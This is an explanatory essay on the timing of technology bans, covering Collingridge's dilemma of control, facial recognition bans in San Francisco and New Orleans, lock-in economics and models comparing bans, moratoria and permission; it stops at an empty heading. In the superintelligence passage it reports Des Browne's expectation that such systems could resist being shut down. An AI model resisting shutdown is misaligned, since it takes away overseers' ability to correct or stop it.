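# When to ban a technology: acting before institutions come to depend on it

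## What it means for a ban to come in time

Governments usually regulate a new technology by setting conditions on its use, but sometimes they forbid it. A ban forbids making, acquiring or using a technology, with no end date. A moratorium is meant to be temporary and ends on a set date or once stated conditions are met. Lawmakers have imposed both at very different points in a technology's life, and researchers disagree about how much the timing matters.

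Two American cities banned police use of facial recognition at different stages of its adoption. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first city in the United States to forbid its police to use the software, which identifies people by comparing images of their faces with stored photographs, according to PBS NewsHour's *San Francisco bans use of facial recognition technology by police* (2019). The city's police had run a trial between 2013 and 2017 but were not using the software at the time of the ban, according to TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*, so the ban mostly kept a tool out. In New Orleans, The Lens' *New Orleans Police Department using facial recognition despite years of denial* (2020) revealed in November 2020 that the city's police had access to the software through state and federal partners. The city council banned it a month later.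 By then detectives had a formal system for sending search requests to the state, according to emails described in The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020), so the council was taking away a tool the police already used.

### The dilemma of control

The standard account of why this difference should matter comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. Collingridge began with two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects. Somebody has to know that the technology has or will have such effects, and it has to be possible to change the technology to avoid them. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time. While a technology is young, people know too little about its consequences to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control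 has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Collingridge called this the dilemma of control.

Collingridge's main illustration was the car, an example retold in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996). In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the changes in social life that followed. Decades later those effects were obvious, but changing the car had become very hard. Collingridge called the 1908 situation the "prediction horn" of the dilemma and the later one the "control horn".

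What makes the control horn sharp is entrenchment: the growth of dependence on a technology, in budgets, skills, contracts and interests, that makes withdrawing it costly. In Collingridge's account technologies come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. A related term is the window, the period in which lawmakers can still adopt and enforce a ban at acceptable cost. Entrenchment closes the window. The dilemma can then be put as a claim about two dates, the date on which good evidence of harm arrives and the date on which the window closes. Collingridge's pessimistic thought was that the second date usually comes before the first. (His own answer was to favour technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to correct.)

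Whether the burden of a ban is "acceptable" is a matter of judgement. A police chief may find it prohibitive while someone the software has wrongly identified finds it trivial, and the burden the public will accept can change after a scandal. So the window for a ban has no fixed closing date that an observer could determine from sales figures.

Evidence of harm may sometimes arrive in time to act on. Liebert and Schmidt, in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), question three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and who has the power to act. The assumption about knowledge looks the weakest. Croy objects that foresight comes in degrees. Someone in 1990 could forecast the consequences of the electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of the petrol car. Parson makes a similar point about pollution in *Social Control of Technological Risks*,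 a law review article. When a new machine burns a familiar fuel and emits familiar gases, regulators already understand the danger. The hard cases, for Parson, are those in which scientists discover that something already on sale does harm in a way not known before, as with the chlorofluorocarbons that damage the ozone layer.

Parson also disputes the idea that control fails once a technology has spread. Industrial countries began to clean up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road, but they succeeded. On this evidence, the dilemma describes a real tension but not an impossibility. The evidence offers less support for late bans than for other late rules, however, because cleaner engines let drivers keep their cars and manufacturers keep their market. A ban requires people to give the technology up, so it has to overcome all of the entrenchment rather than the part an emissions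 standard faces.

### The stages at which a ban can fall

"Early" and "late" are too vague for comparing cases, so it helps to separate four stages: research, first use, purchase by institutions, and mass use.

A ban on research stops experiments before there is any product. People know least about a technology at this stage, but they have unusually strong control over it. Parson points out that research depends heavily on public money, which funders can withhold, and that researchers in a field tend to form small, close networks in which they can debate the risks. Public agencies' decisions also influence privately funded scientists. In the early 1970s, biologists halted some of the first experiments in recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms, while experts assessed the danger. Work then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. The experts disagreed about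 whether the danger even deserved serious study, as one would expect from the prediction horn.

At first use, a few pioneers try the technology on real people or in real operations, such as a clinic's first patients or a pilot scheme in one police department. Evidence starts to come in. Few people would lose much from a ban, because hardly anyone has reorganised their work around the technology.

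That changes when institutions buy the technology. A police force or hospital that buys a system also trains staff, signs contracts and writes procedures that assume the system will be there next year. A ban now has identifiable opponents with something to lose. Institutions can reach this stage without buying the technology, as long as they have come to rely on it. The New Orleans police never owned facial recognition software, a fact they cited to explain their earlier denials, but they had been getting results from agencies that did.

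Finally, in mass use, the public has the technology at home or in its pocket. Enforcement then has to reach a great many people, many of whom will not think of what they are doing as the banned activity.

One technology can be at several of these stages at once. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors made it unlawful for city departments to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition, but did not restrict businesses or residents. Within months the rule conflicted with a widespread use of the technology, because city employees carried phones that unlock by recognising the owner's face. Engadget's *San Francisco loosens facial recognition ban to allow newer iPhones* (2019) reports that in December 2019 the supervisors amended the rule to let staff keep the phones, provided they typed in a passcode instead. The ban came early for police surveillance but late for phones, so anyone who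 claims that a ban came in time has to specify which users and which use they mean.

### Three tests of success

People who call a ban a success may mean quite different things by it. Three tests keep the meanings apart.

Adoption means that a body with the authority to do so passed a binding rule. Petitions, open letters and draft treaties do not count. Obedience means that the people and organisations under the rule stop using the technology, or never start, and do not get the same results by a workaround, meaning use of the banned technology through another agency, company or country. Duration means that the rule stays in force, without repeal or exceptions that defeat its purpose. A moratorium only has to last until its end date or until its conditions are met, so one that expires on schedule has not failed.

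A ban can succeed on some of these measures and fail on others, as an invented example shows. Suppose a county with forty schools bans cameras that claim to read pupils' emotions, and all forty schools take the cameras down. Two years later, after a stabbing, a newly elected council repeals the ban. That ban succeeds on adoption and obedience but fails on duration. Suppose instead that the ban stays on the books for ten years, but twelve of the schools send their ordinary security footage to a contractor in the next county, who runs the emotion software there and emails back a list of names. This ban succeeds on adoption and duration but fails on obedience. Someone who looked only at the statute book would rank the second ban above the first, though a pupil at one of the twelve schools probably would not.

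Real cities have partly reversed their bans on facial recognition or been accused of breaking them. New Orleans adopted its ban by six votes to one, then partly reversed it by four votes to two in July 2022, letting police request facial recognition searches when investigating violent crimes, according to Police Magazine's *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2022). The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, says records strongly suggest that officers were still breaking the city's law on the technology in November 2025. Opponents of surveillance have sued San Francisco, accusing it of violating its 2019 ban, one of them told 48 Hills, a local news site.

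None of the tests measures whether a ban was a good idea. A county could ban something harmless and useful, obey the ban, and keep it for a century. Lawmakers who act earlier also have a harder time judging whether a ban is a good idea, because they know less about what they are giving up.

### Why the cases are hard to compare

Comparing how many early and late bans held would be a misleading test of whether early bans work better, because demand for a technology affects both when it is banned and whether the ban holds. A technology that few people want spreads slowly and is easy to ban, so a ban on it will tend to be early and to hold, even if the timing made no difference. A technology in great demand spreads before lawmakers act, and its users then fight the ban.

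A hypothetical example shows how large the illusion can be. In a set of 100 bans, half are on wanted technologies and half are on unwanted ones. Timing has no effect, so 90% of bans on unwanted technologies hold and 30% of bans on wanted ones do, whether they come early or late. Most of the early bans are on unwanted technologies, and most of the late bans are on wanted ones.

| | Unwanted technologies | Wanted technologies | All bans that held |
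|---|---|---|---|
| 50 early bans | 36 of 40 held | 3 of 10 held | 39 (78%) |
| 50 late bans | 9 of 10 held | 12 of 40 held | 21 (42%) |

Early bans appear to succeed nearly twice as often as late ones, and the whole difference comes from demand.

Something similar happened in New Orleans in July 2020, when a city official assured the council that the city had no facial recognition technology available for its use. A councilwoman remarked on the apparent consensus against it. The chief of staff to the ordinance's sponsor later told The Lens that, on that understanding, there would be "no issue with an outright ban". After the official's assurance, however, the police superintendent told him that the police were using it. The superintendent and some council members then asked for a delay so that the department could write a policy. The same ordinance also banned devices that imitate mobile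 phone towers to intercept calls, which the city said it did not use, and a kind of tracking software that the city said it had stopped using in 2019. Officials can easily ban a technology they believe they do not have, so a list of such bans would provide little evidence about timing.

The New Orleans council passed its facial recognition ban after learning that police were using the technology, so existing use does not always make a ban impossible. The later retreat from the ban may reflect reliance that had built up before 2020, but it may equally reflect the city's surge in violent crime in 2022, which could have undone an early ban just as well.

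San Francisco is a better test of an early ban than it first appears, because its police had shown some interest in facial recognition. Besides the trial that ended in 2017, they began a 90-day test of a system for searching mugshots in January 2019, just as politicians were proposing the ban. According to Engadget, they switched off access when the test ended but dismantled the servers only after the ban took effect in July. These trials are evidence of demand, though weaker evidence than a signed contract would be.

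A second difficulty is that an early ban which holds is hard to judge, because if nobody uses the technology, nobody finds out whether it would have caused the feared harm. Parson notes a similar puzzle about the recombinant DNA experiments. They went ahead after the halt without catastrophe, but that could be because the experts judged the risk well or because everyone was lucky.

Researchers can still make useful comparisons despite these problems. They can look for signs that demand existed before a ban, such as trials, purchases and lobbying, and they can compare places that banned the same technology at different stages. They should also count technologies that someone proposed banning but no legislature banned, since a list of enacted bans leaves those out.

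### Four cases and three views

Four technologies at different stages offer the most useful material on timing. American cities have banned police use of facial recognition since 2019, some before their police relied on it and some after. Moratoria on heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm used to start a pregnancy so that children can inherit the change, came before any approved clinical use. Autonomous weapons, which once activated select and attack targets without further human intervention, are entering service while governments negotiate. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that countries meeting in Geneva on 21 November 2026 agreed only to open a path towards an international agreement on regulating these weapons. Proposals to pause frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given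 time, would stop the development of systems more capable than those that exist.

There are three competing views of such cases. The first is that lawmakers should ban a dangerous technology before anyone depends on it, even if the evidence is thin, because they won't be able to ban it once it is entrenched. The second is that they should wait until the harms are known, because early bans are based on guesses and give up benefits that nobody has seen yet. The third is that the timing matters less than whether rivals are racing to use the technology, whether a good substitute exists, and whether a shocking event has turned public opinion against it.

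## The case for banning before anyone depends on the technology

Supporters of early bans argue that people who use a technology become less able to judge it and less willing to give it up. In *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (2018), law and computer science professor Woodrow Hartzog and philosophy professor Evan Selinger compared facial recognition to the Trojan horse. They expected people to welcome the software for conveniences such as photo collections that instantly find every picture of a child at summer camp. People would discover how well it also suits an oppressive government only after letting it into their homes and phones.

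A year later, in *What Happens When Employers Can Read Your Facial Expressions?*, Hartzog and Selinger called for a ban on public and private use of facial recognition "before we grow so dependent on it that we accept its inevitable harms". They wanted to stop governments from buying the software and building the databases of faces it needs. They allowed that good policies might one day justify lifting the ban, but doubted it.

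In *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology*, Selinger and Hartzog (2020) pointed out that cameras can capture faces from far away and in crowds, and that the FBI could already search about 640 million photographs on file, compared with 145 million fingerprint records. Better accuracy would not help, in their view, because officials would use a reliable system more often. They described police use as already "routine" but still wanted a ban. To critics who said it was too late, they replied by listing thirteen cities and towns that had passed bans. So they regard dependence as making a ban harder but not impossible.

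Andrea Miotti, the founder of the non-profit ControlAI, makes a similar argument about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual work. In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". But Miotti's deadline depends on how long a ban would remain enforceable. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argued that governments could enforce a ban today because advanced AI requires a large and visible industry. One company in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, one in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and satellites can spot the data centres. As chips and algorithms improve, developers may need so little equipment that inspectors can no longer find them, possibly within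 a few years. A ban could then come too late even if nobody had begun to depend on superintelligence.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, gives another reason to act quickly in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026). He expects superintelligent systems to be able to resist being shut down, so he argues that the chance to prevent disaster "will not be offered to us a second time". His argument depends on the claim that people would lose control of such systems, whereas the argument from entrenchment applies even to tools that anyone can switch off but that their users would rather keep.

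### How dependence builds up

Money already spent makes a technology cheap to keep. Liebowitz and Margolis explain in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that a firm will keep using old equipment as long as running it costs less than buying and running a replacement. Suppose a police force can install face-matching software for $500,000 and run it for $50,000 a year, or get equally good results from extra detective work at $100,000 a year. Over five years the software costs $750,000 and the detective work $500,000, so a careful force would choose the detective work. But once the force has paid for the installation, five more years of software cost only $250,000, half as much as the detective work. A contract with years left to run has the same effect if the force owes the fee whether or not it uses the software. On a much larger scale, *The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025) described technology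 companies spending billions of dollars trying to reach superintelligence.

Training also keeps people using a technology, even after the original reason for its design has gone. The economist Brian Arthur describes how this happened with the typewriter keyboard in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged the keys to stop the typing bars from jamming, and a sewing-machine factory made about a thousand of his typewriters. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout, teachers taught it, and other manufacturers copied it. The New Orleans detectives' system for requesting searches is a similar police routine.

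Once a technology is in use, its sellers and users have a reason to lobby against a ban. In 2020 IBM left the facial recognition business, Amazon suspended sales to police for a year, and Microsoft said it would wait for a national law. Selinger and Hartzog noted that Clearview AI, which had collected three billion faces from the internet, was eager to take over the business these companies gave up. A company that depends on such searches for its revenue has far more to lose from a ban than one that sells many other things. Users can lobby too, as the New Orleans police superintendent did. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, Miotti discusses lobbying by AI companies and draws comparisons with tobacco regulation.

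*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* compares a technology that is tied to many others with a train on a track. Railways themselves have such ties. According to *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, a railway gains more from a particular gauge, the distance between the rails, when more of its connecting lines use the same one. A line that changes its gauge alone has to replace its rolling stock and loses its through traffic. Facial recognition could acquire similar connections. Selinger and Hartzog describe it as "ready to plug into police body cameras and other systems". If a police force's cameras, evidence files and door locks all used one face-matching service, a ban would disrupt all of them.

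Institutions can become more dependent on a technology when the law doesn't restrict it. American police can check a photograph against a database without a warrant, Selinger and Hartzog explain, because the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches has not historically covered what people willingly show in public. Agencies have also searched driving licence photographs without asking legislatures for permission. A later ban then affects people who followed the rules. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes this complaint in its title about one of the American and British bills that Perrigo (2026) describes in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Del Schlangen, Reason's critic, says that by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If so, a ban that Miotti's side would call early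 would come after some people had started using the technology. Courts can still introduce limits, as the US Supreme Court did in 2018 when it held that people keep some protection from searches even in public places.

Changes in what people regard as normal are the hardest to measure. Hartzog argues in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* that even harmless uses can make people accept dangerous ones. Hartzog and Selinger had warned earlier that without a ban, people "won't know what it's like to be in public without being automatically identified", a line quoted in Stanford CIS's *We Built an ‘Unbelievable’ (but Legal) Facial Recognition Machine*. San Francisco's exception for face-unlocking phones is a small piece of evidence for this forecast, but testing it would require surveys taken before and after adoption.

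### Arthur's model of lock-in

Some of these mechanisms grow stronger with every new user. Arthur (1989) studied this effect with a simple model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes an immediate, permanent choice. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each purchase improves the chosen technology for the next buyer because makers learn from experience.

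Some invented numbers show how this works. With no earlier purchases, a buyer who prefers A gets a payoff of 10 from A and 5 from B, and a buyer who prefers B gets the reverse. Every earlier purchase of a technology adds 2 to its payoff. Suppose the first seven buyers arrive in this order:

| Buyer | Natural preference | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
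| 1 | A | 10 | 5 | A | 1 |
| 2 | B | 7 | 10 | B | 0 |
| 3 | A | 12 | 7 | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | 14 | 7 | A | 2 |
| 5 | A | 16 | 7 | A | 3 |
| 6 | B | 13 | 12 | A | 4 |
| 7 | B | 15 | 12 | A | 5 |

The sixth buyer prefers B but chooses A, and every later buyer will also choose A. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the lead needed for this as the strength of the buyer's preference divided by the benefit of each earlier purchase. Here that is 5/2, or 2.5, so a lead of three purchases is enough.

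Until one technology is three purchases ahead, each buyer is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Reaching that point takes nine purchases on average. Each technology starts with an even chance of winning, but a lead of one raises A's chance to two in three, and a lead of two raises it to five in six. Chance differences in the timing of early purchases can therefore decide which technology wins, even if it isn't the better one.

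Reversing the outcome soon becomes expensive. A subsidy of just over 1 would have persuaded the sixth buyer to stay with B. After another hundred purchases of A, a buyer with the same preference would need more than 201. Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies have little effect once a market has locked in. But lock-in depends on payoffs that keep rising. If a technology became less attractive as more people bought it, the two technologies would share the market. Arthur noted in the 1983 paper that they can also share it if the gains from experience level off.

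The model compares two rival technologies, whereas a ban is a choice between having a technology and doing without it. To apply the model, we have to treat doing without as option B, which becomes no better when another police force abstains. Suppose its payoff stays at 5 for keen forces and 10 for reluctant ones, while the payoff from the software still rises by 2 with each purchase. A reluctant force will now buy the software once three others have, however many have abstained. If the forces voted on a ban before the first purchase, they would split evenly. After the third, they would all vote against it, so lawmakers who wait are in effect letting the keenest forces decide.

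This result favours early bans, but it rests on assumptions that may not hold. One is that the software becomes more useful as more police forces adopt it. That is plausible where agencies share databases, and Selinger and Hartzog cite an estimate that at least one in four American state or local police departments could search its own or another agency's system. Another is that forces cannot wait or change their minds, although a real force can postpone a purchase or cancel a contract. The model also counts only the buyers' payoffs, which leaves out people the software wrongly identifies, who can vote, sue or talk to a newspaper. Finally, a ban removes an option entirely, while a tax only makes it more expensive. The model helps explain why users would fight a late ban, but it doesn't show that they would win.

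### The objection that harmful lock-in is rare

Liebowitz and Margolis argue that it is very hard to find a proven case of a market stuck with the wrong technology when it could have done better. They accept that early choices have lasting effects and that people sometimes regret choices made in good faith. They doubt claims of avoidable error, in which people stayed with a worse option even though somebody knew of a better one and had a feasible way to reach it.

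Anyone who could correct such an error would profit. Liebowitz and Margolis rework an example of Arthur's in which A gives the first user a payoff of 10 and B gives only 4, but B becomes better once enough people have joined. Someone who owns B can pay early users to join and recover the money from later ones. They calculate that, with a hundred users expected, the owner of A could profitably spend at most 1,450 on attracting people, while the owner of B could spend up to 2,090 and so outbid the owner of A.

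They also point to home video recorders. Sony began selling its Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977 RCA brought out a machine using the rival VHS format, which could record for four hours, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. An early lead did not hold buyers who wanted longer tapes. As for the keyboard, Liebowitz and Margolis consider the usual story of an inferior layout highly problematic. (It can still illustrate how training creates dependence, since typists would resist relearning a good layout as much as a bad one.)

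One reply is that there is little evidence of how well a losing technology would have done, because nobody develops it. Arthur's example is the steam car. A 1970 NASA study concluded that a steam engine could be built that weighed about as much as a conventional one and cost no more to fuel. Adopting the conventional engine may therefore have been a mistake, though the study doesn't prove that it was.

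A stronger reply is that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on an owner, and a ban has none. Nobody owns the absence of facial recognition, so nobody can earn back the cost of paying police forces to give it up. The people under surveillance would gain most, but they are not the software's customers, so competition may do nothing for them even if it rescues buyers from a bad video format.

Liebowitz and Margolis concede that people can regret a choice and find it costly to change. This concession also helps supporters of early bans, because it describes the outcome Collingridge feared, whether or not an economist would call it an error. But if nobody could have foreseen the harm, an early ban would have been a guess. Hartzog and Selinger would answer that facial recognition had already shown its dangers by 2020, when Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams and held him for almost 30 hours.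 The case for acting early is most convincing for a technology like this, whose harms are visible in its first uses, and weaker where the harm is still conjecture.

### What the view predicts

If dependence matters as much as these writers think, bans passed before institutions buy a technology should last longer than bans passed afterward, at least among places where demand for it was similar. The later bans should also contain more exceptions to protect existing uses.

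The 1995 treaty ban on blinding lasers, which governments agreed before the weapons came into wide use, fits this pattern, but one case cannot show whether early timing or weak demand explains the result. The cities that have repealed or loosened their bans on facial recognition provide a better test. It would seriously weaken the argument from dependence if cities whose police had never used the technology abandoned their bans as readily as cities whose police had. Miotti's argument leads to a separate prediction, that a ban on superintelligence will become harder to enforce as the necessary equipment shrinks, even if no institution has bought the technology.

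## The case for waiting until the harms are known

Opponents of early bans reply that lawmakers who act before they have evidence are guessing, and that a wrong guess can cause large losses. Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, emphasizes the benefits that a ban prevents. Collingridge stressed the limits of foresight and therefore favoured technologies that are easy to correct.

### Benefits nobody has seen yet

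In Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer argues that people should generally be free to try new things without asking for approval first. He expects policy guided by fear of hypothetical worst cases to reduce innovation, leading to fewer services, higher prices and slower growth. He also expects it to reduce "social learning", because people discover much of what a technology is good and bad for by using it. In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he says that "everything new is feared until it is demanded" and warns that established companies can use regulation to shut out competitors.

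The benefits lost to a ban are easy to overlook because the people a banned product would have helped usually never find out, while people injured by a product can complain to a newspaper. Nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the clearest case of his dilemma, shows how large these hidden losses can be. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the 1986 Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people soon afterwards, with about 4,000 later cancer deaths projected. Pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010 alone. A country that had banned nuclear power early and burned coal instead could have replaced a frightening danger with a deadlier one. The comparison has limits, because a few decades may be too short to judge rare disasters, and someone could still divert nuclear material to weapons.

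Defenders of open innovation have made the same case against pausing AI. In *On Pausing AI*, Thierer (2023) endorsed AI scientists Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun's view that governments should address the risks of specific applications but not stop development of the underlying capabilities. Londoño (2026), in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, called a pause "the wrong solution". *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argued more mildly that early legislation is sometimes sensible, but that more often "the instinct to legislate outruns its justification".

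This argument relies on guesswork, the same weakness it criticizes in the case for a ban, because it appeals to benefits nobody has seen. Thierer's point about learning is stronger, because using a technology produces evidence that no committee could have produced beforehand. But that evidence helps only if people can still act on it when it comes.

### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge made the ability to act on evidence the main test of a technology. Genus and Stirling found that later researchers often cite his dilemma but pay much less attention to his answer to it. Collingridge followed the philosopher Karl Popper in treating error as unavoidable. He therefore rejected the idea that a decision is rational only if someone can fully justify it in advance, and asked how quickly and cheaply people could discover and correct their mistakes. He called this quality corrigibility.

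Some technologies are much easier to correct than others. Collingridge preferred those with low fixed costs, because people who abandon them lose little, and he wanted societies to keep alternatives in use. He saw long construction times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure as signs that a technology would be hard to correct. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Many small power stations may produce electricity less cheaply than a few huge ones, but a design mistake in a small station costs less to fix. A police force that took this advice might rent face-matching software by the month and have its detectives regularly practise working without it.

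The need to keep decisions correctable sometimes favours an early ban. Collingridge thought people should avoid decisions that they cannot take in small steps. By that rule, they would refuse a technology that nobody could withdraw, even before there was any evidence of harm.

Whether waiting produces good evidence also depends on who is looking for it. Collingridge worried that a few experts could dominate a field, as Robert Kehoe did in the 1930s, when his findings on lead in the environment led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Genus and Stirling think Collingridge described this problem well but didn't solve it. He did not explain how to identify the people a technology affects or how to give them influence against powerful interests. They add that his preference for small steps is poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which may require large changes quickly.

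*Radical Optionality* proposes something close to Collingridge's remedy for AI. Governments would prepare to regulate by building strong institutions with flexible powers and the information they need. Taxpayers would pay for this, and AI companies would bear almost no burden. This preparation would help governments respond faster later, but it would not stop schools, hospitals or police forces from coming to depend on AI in the meantime.

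### Option value

Economists can quantify the advantage of keeping a choice open as its option value, the expected gain from delaying an irreversible step until more information arrives. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed the idea for decisions about the natural environment. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model as a choice between preserving and developing land over two periods. Development is permanent, and the planner learns the value of each use at the start of the second period.

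Suppose a dam would be worth 10 in the second period, while the untouched valley would be worth either 0 or 16, with equal chances. The valley is worth 8 on average, so a planner who had to decide now would build the dam. A planner who waits can build if the valley turns out to be worth 0 and preserve it if it turns out to be worth 16. Waiting therefore yields 13 on average, 3 more than building now, and this difference is the option value. Building at once makes sense only if it brings more than 3 in extra benefits in the first period.

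Option value is never negative, because a planner who has waited can still make the choice they would have made before. It depends on three conditions, which the OECD lists as uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, so waiting has no option value if it would teach the planner nothing. Fisher points out that option value exists even if the planner does not dislike risk.

This reasoning favours a moratorium over rapid adoption that nobody can reverse. It also counts against a ban that lawmakers would never reconsider, since such a ban makes later discoveries useless. But the planner in the model learns about the valley without building anything, whereas people learn about the harms of many technologies mainly by using them.

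### How fast to adopt a risky technology

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a new technology that improves faster than the older one it could replace throughout the economy. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some of the industries using it would then be unable to switch back. They mention language models in secondary schools as a possible example, since these might be impossible to remove even after evidence that they harm learning. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage, and that society learns about the danger simply as time passes without a disaster.

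An industry should adopt the technology once the extra output outweighs the expected loss from being stuck with it. In one illustration, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If so, it arrives at a rate of 5% a year, and half the industries using the technology cannot switch back. An industry that adopts at the start faces a yearly risk of 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5%, of being stuck. Multiplying that risk by all the later losses gives the expected loss from another year's use. The chance that a disaster is coming falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and to about 3% after 40, so more industries should adopt as time passes.

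Adoption should start slowly and then speed up. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years when it improves by 3.8%. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because the possible damage grows too, while the future gains are so large that a short delay hardly reduces them. The reverse is true in industries where the damage would be small compared with the output. Companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. One remedy is to ban the technology temporarily in the industries where it could do the most damage and allow it elsewhere.

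These conclusions depend heavily on how people learn about harms. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) replaced Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption with one where harms appear only through use and are easier to detect with more use. If users can later give up the technology, the need to learn is a reason to adopt it faster. If they can't, a government that expects the technology to be beneficial should slow adoption, while a more pessimistic one may still want to allow a little use as an experiment.

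Gans thinks laboratory testing works well for products such as drugs, but less well when the effects depend on how people respond. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test and still change behaviour once millions of people use it. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that people might learn something from early use, and leave the question to future work.

### A worked example

A small example lets us compare a ban, a moratorium and permission. It has two periods and a technology with a 0.4 chance of being harmful. Each period of use is worth +10 if the technology is harmless and −20 if it is harmful, and one period of use reveals which it is. A permanent ban is worth 0.

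The reversal chance, r, is the probability that a technology found harmful after deployment can be withdrawn. The learning chance, q, is the probability that research without deployment shows whether a technology is harmful.

If the government permits the technology, there are three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, use continues | 0.6 | +10 | +10 | +20 |
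| Harmful, withdrawal succeeds | 0.4r | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Harmful, withdrawal fails | 0.4(1 − r) | −20 | −20 | −40 |

Multiplying each total by its probability and adding the results gives 12 − 8r − 16(1 − r), which simplifies to −4 + 8r. Permission therefore beats a permanent ban only if r is above 0.5. If withdrawal is certain to succeed (r = 1), permission is worth 4, even though the first period loses 2 on average. The government accepts that loss to learn, as in Gans's argument.

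A one-period moratorium yields nothing in the first period. In the second, the government lifts it only if research has shown that the technology is harmless. The probability of that is 0.6 × q, and the period of use is then worth 10, so the moratorium is worth 6q. If the research is inconclusive, the government is right to keep the moratorium, because a last period of use would lose 2 on average.

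Permission beats the moratorium when −4 + 8r is greater than 6q. If q is 0.3, the moratorium is worth 1.8, so 8r must exceed 5.8 and r must exceed 0.725. Other values of q give different thresholds:

| Learning chance (q) | Value of the moratorium | Permission wins if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.725 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.875 |
| 0.7 | 4.2 | never |

The first two views differ on r and q. Hartzog and Selinger expect people to become so dependent on facial recognition that they accept its harms, which implies that r is low. Someone who prefers to wait for evidence from use must believe that r is high or that the technology is unlikely to do harm. They will also tend to think that q is low, because a laboratory cannot reproduce what millions of users do. Both are matters of fact. The history of widely used technologies is evidence about r, and research on edited embryos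 that nobody implants is evidence about q, because it shows how much researchers can learn without deployment.

The permanent ban never does better than the moratorium in this example, but this assumes the government won't lift the moratorium without evidence. If the moratorium instead lapses when research finds nothing, its value is 6q − 2(1 − q), or 8q − 2, which is worse than a permanent ban when q is below 0.25. A supporter of bans who expects lobbyists to get moratoria lifted too soon therefore has a reasonable argument for a ban with no end date.

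The comparison also depends on the payoffs, which unseen benefits would raise. If harmless use is worth 12 per period instead of 10, permission is worth −1.6 + 8r and the moratorium 7.2q. With q at 0.3, r now has to exceed only 0.47 for permission to be the better choice. Two people who agree about r and q could still disagree about a ban because one expects the technology to be slightly more useful.

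Extending the example to ten periods can strengthen the case for either permission or a moratorium. If scientists get only one period of research and the government gets only one chance to withdraw the technology, permission is worth −20 + 72r and the moratorium is worth 54q. At q = 0.3, the threshold for r falls to about 0.50. But if scientists keep working during a longer moratorium, with a 0.3 chance of an answer in each period, the threshold rises to about 0.84. A moratorium is therefore much more valuable if someone funds the research.

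*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when to insert an extra period of safety research into the development of AI. In its model, waiting is better only if more capable AI would make the research more productive and early findings would have lost their value by the time they were needed.

Collingridge would probably have distrusted this example, since Genus and Stirling report that he thought methods based on probabilities concealed how little people know. Nobody can measure r for a technology that nobody has tried to withdraw, so the example is more useful for showing where people disagree than for settling the disagreement.

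### Permitting a little at a time

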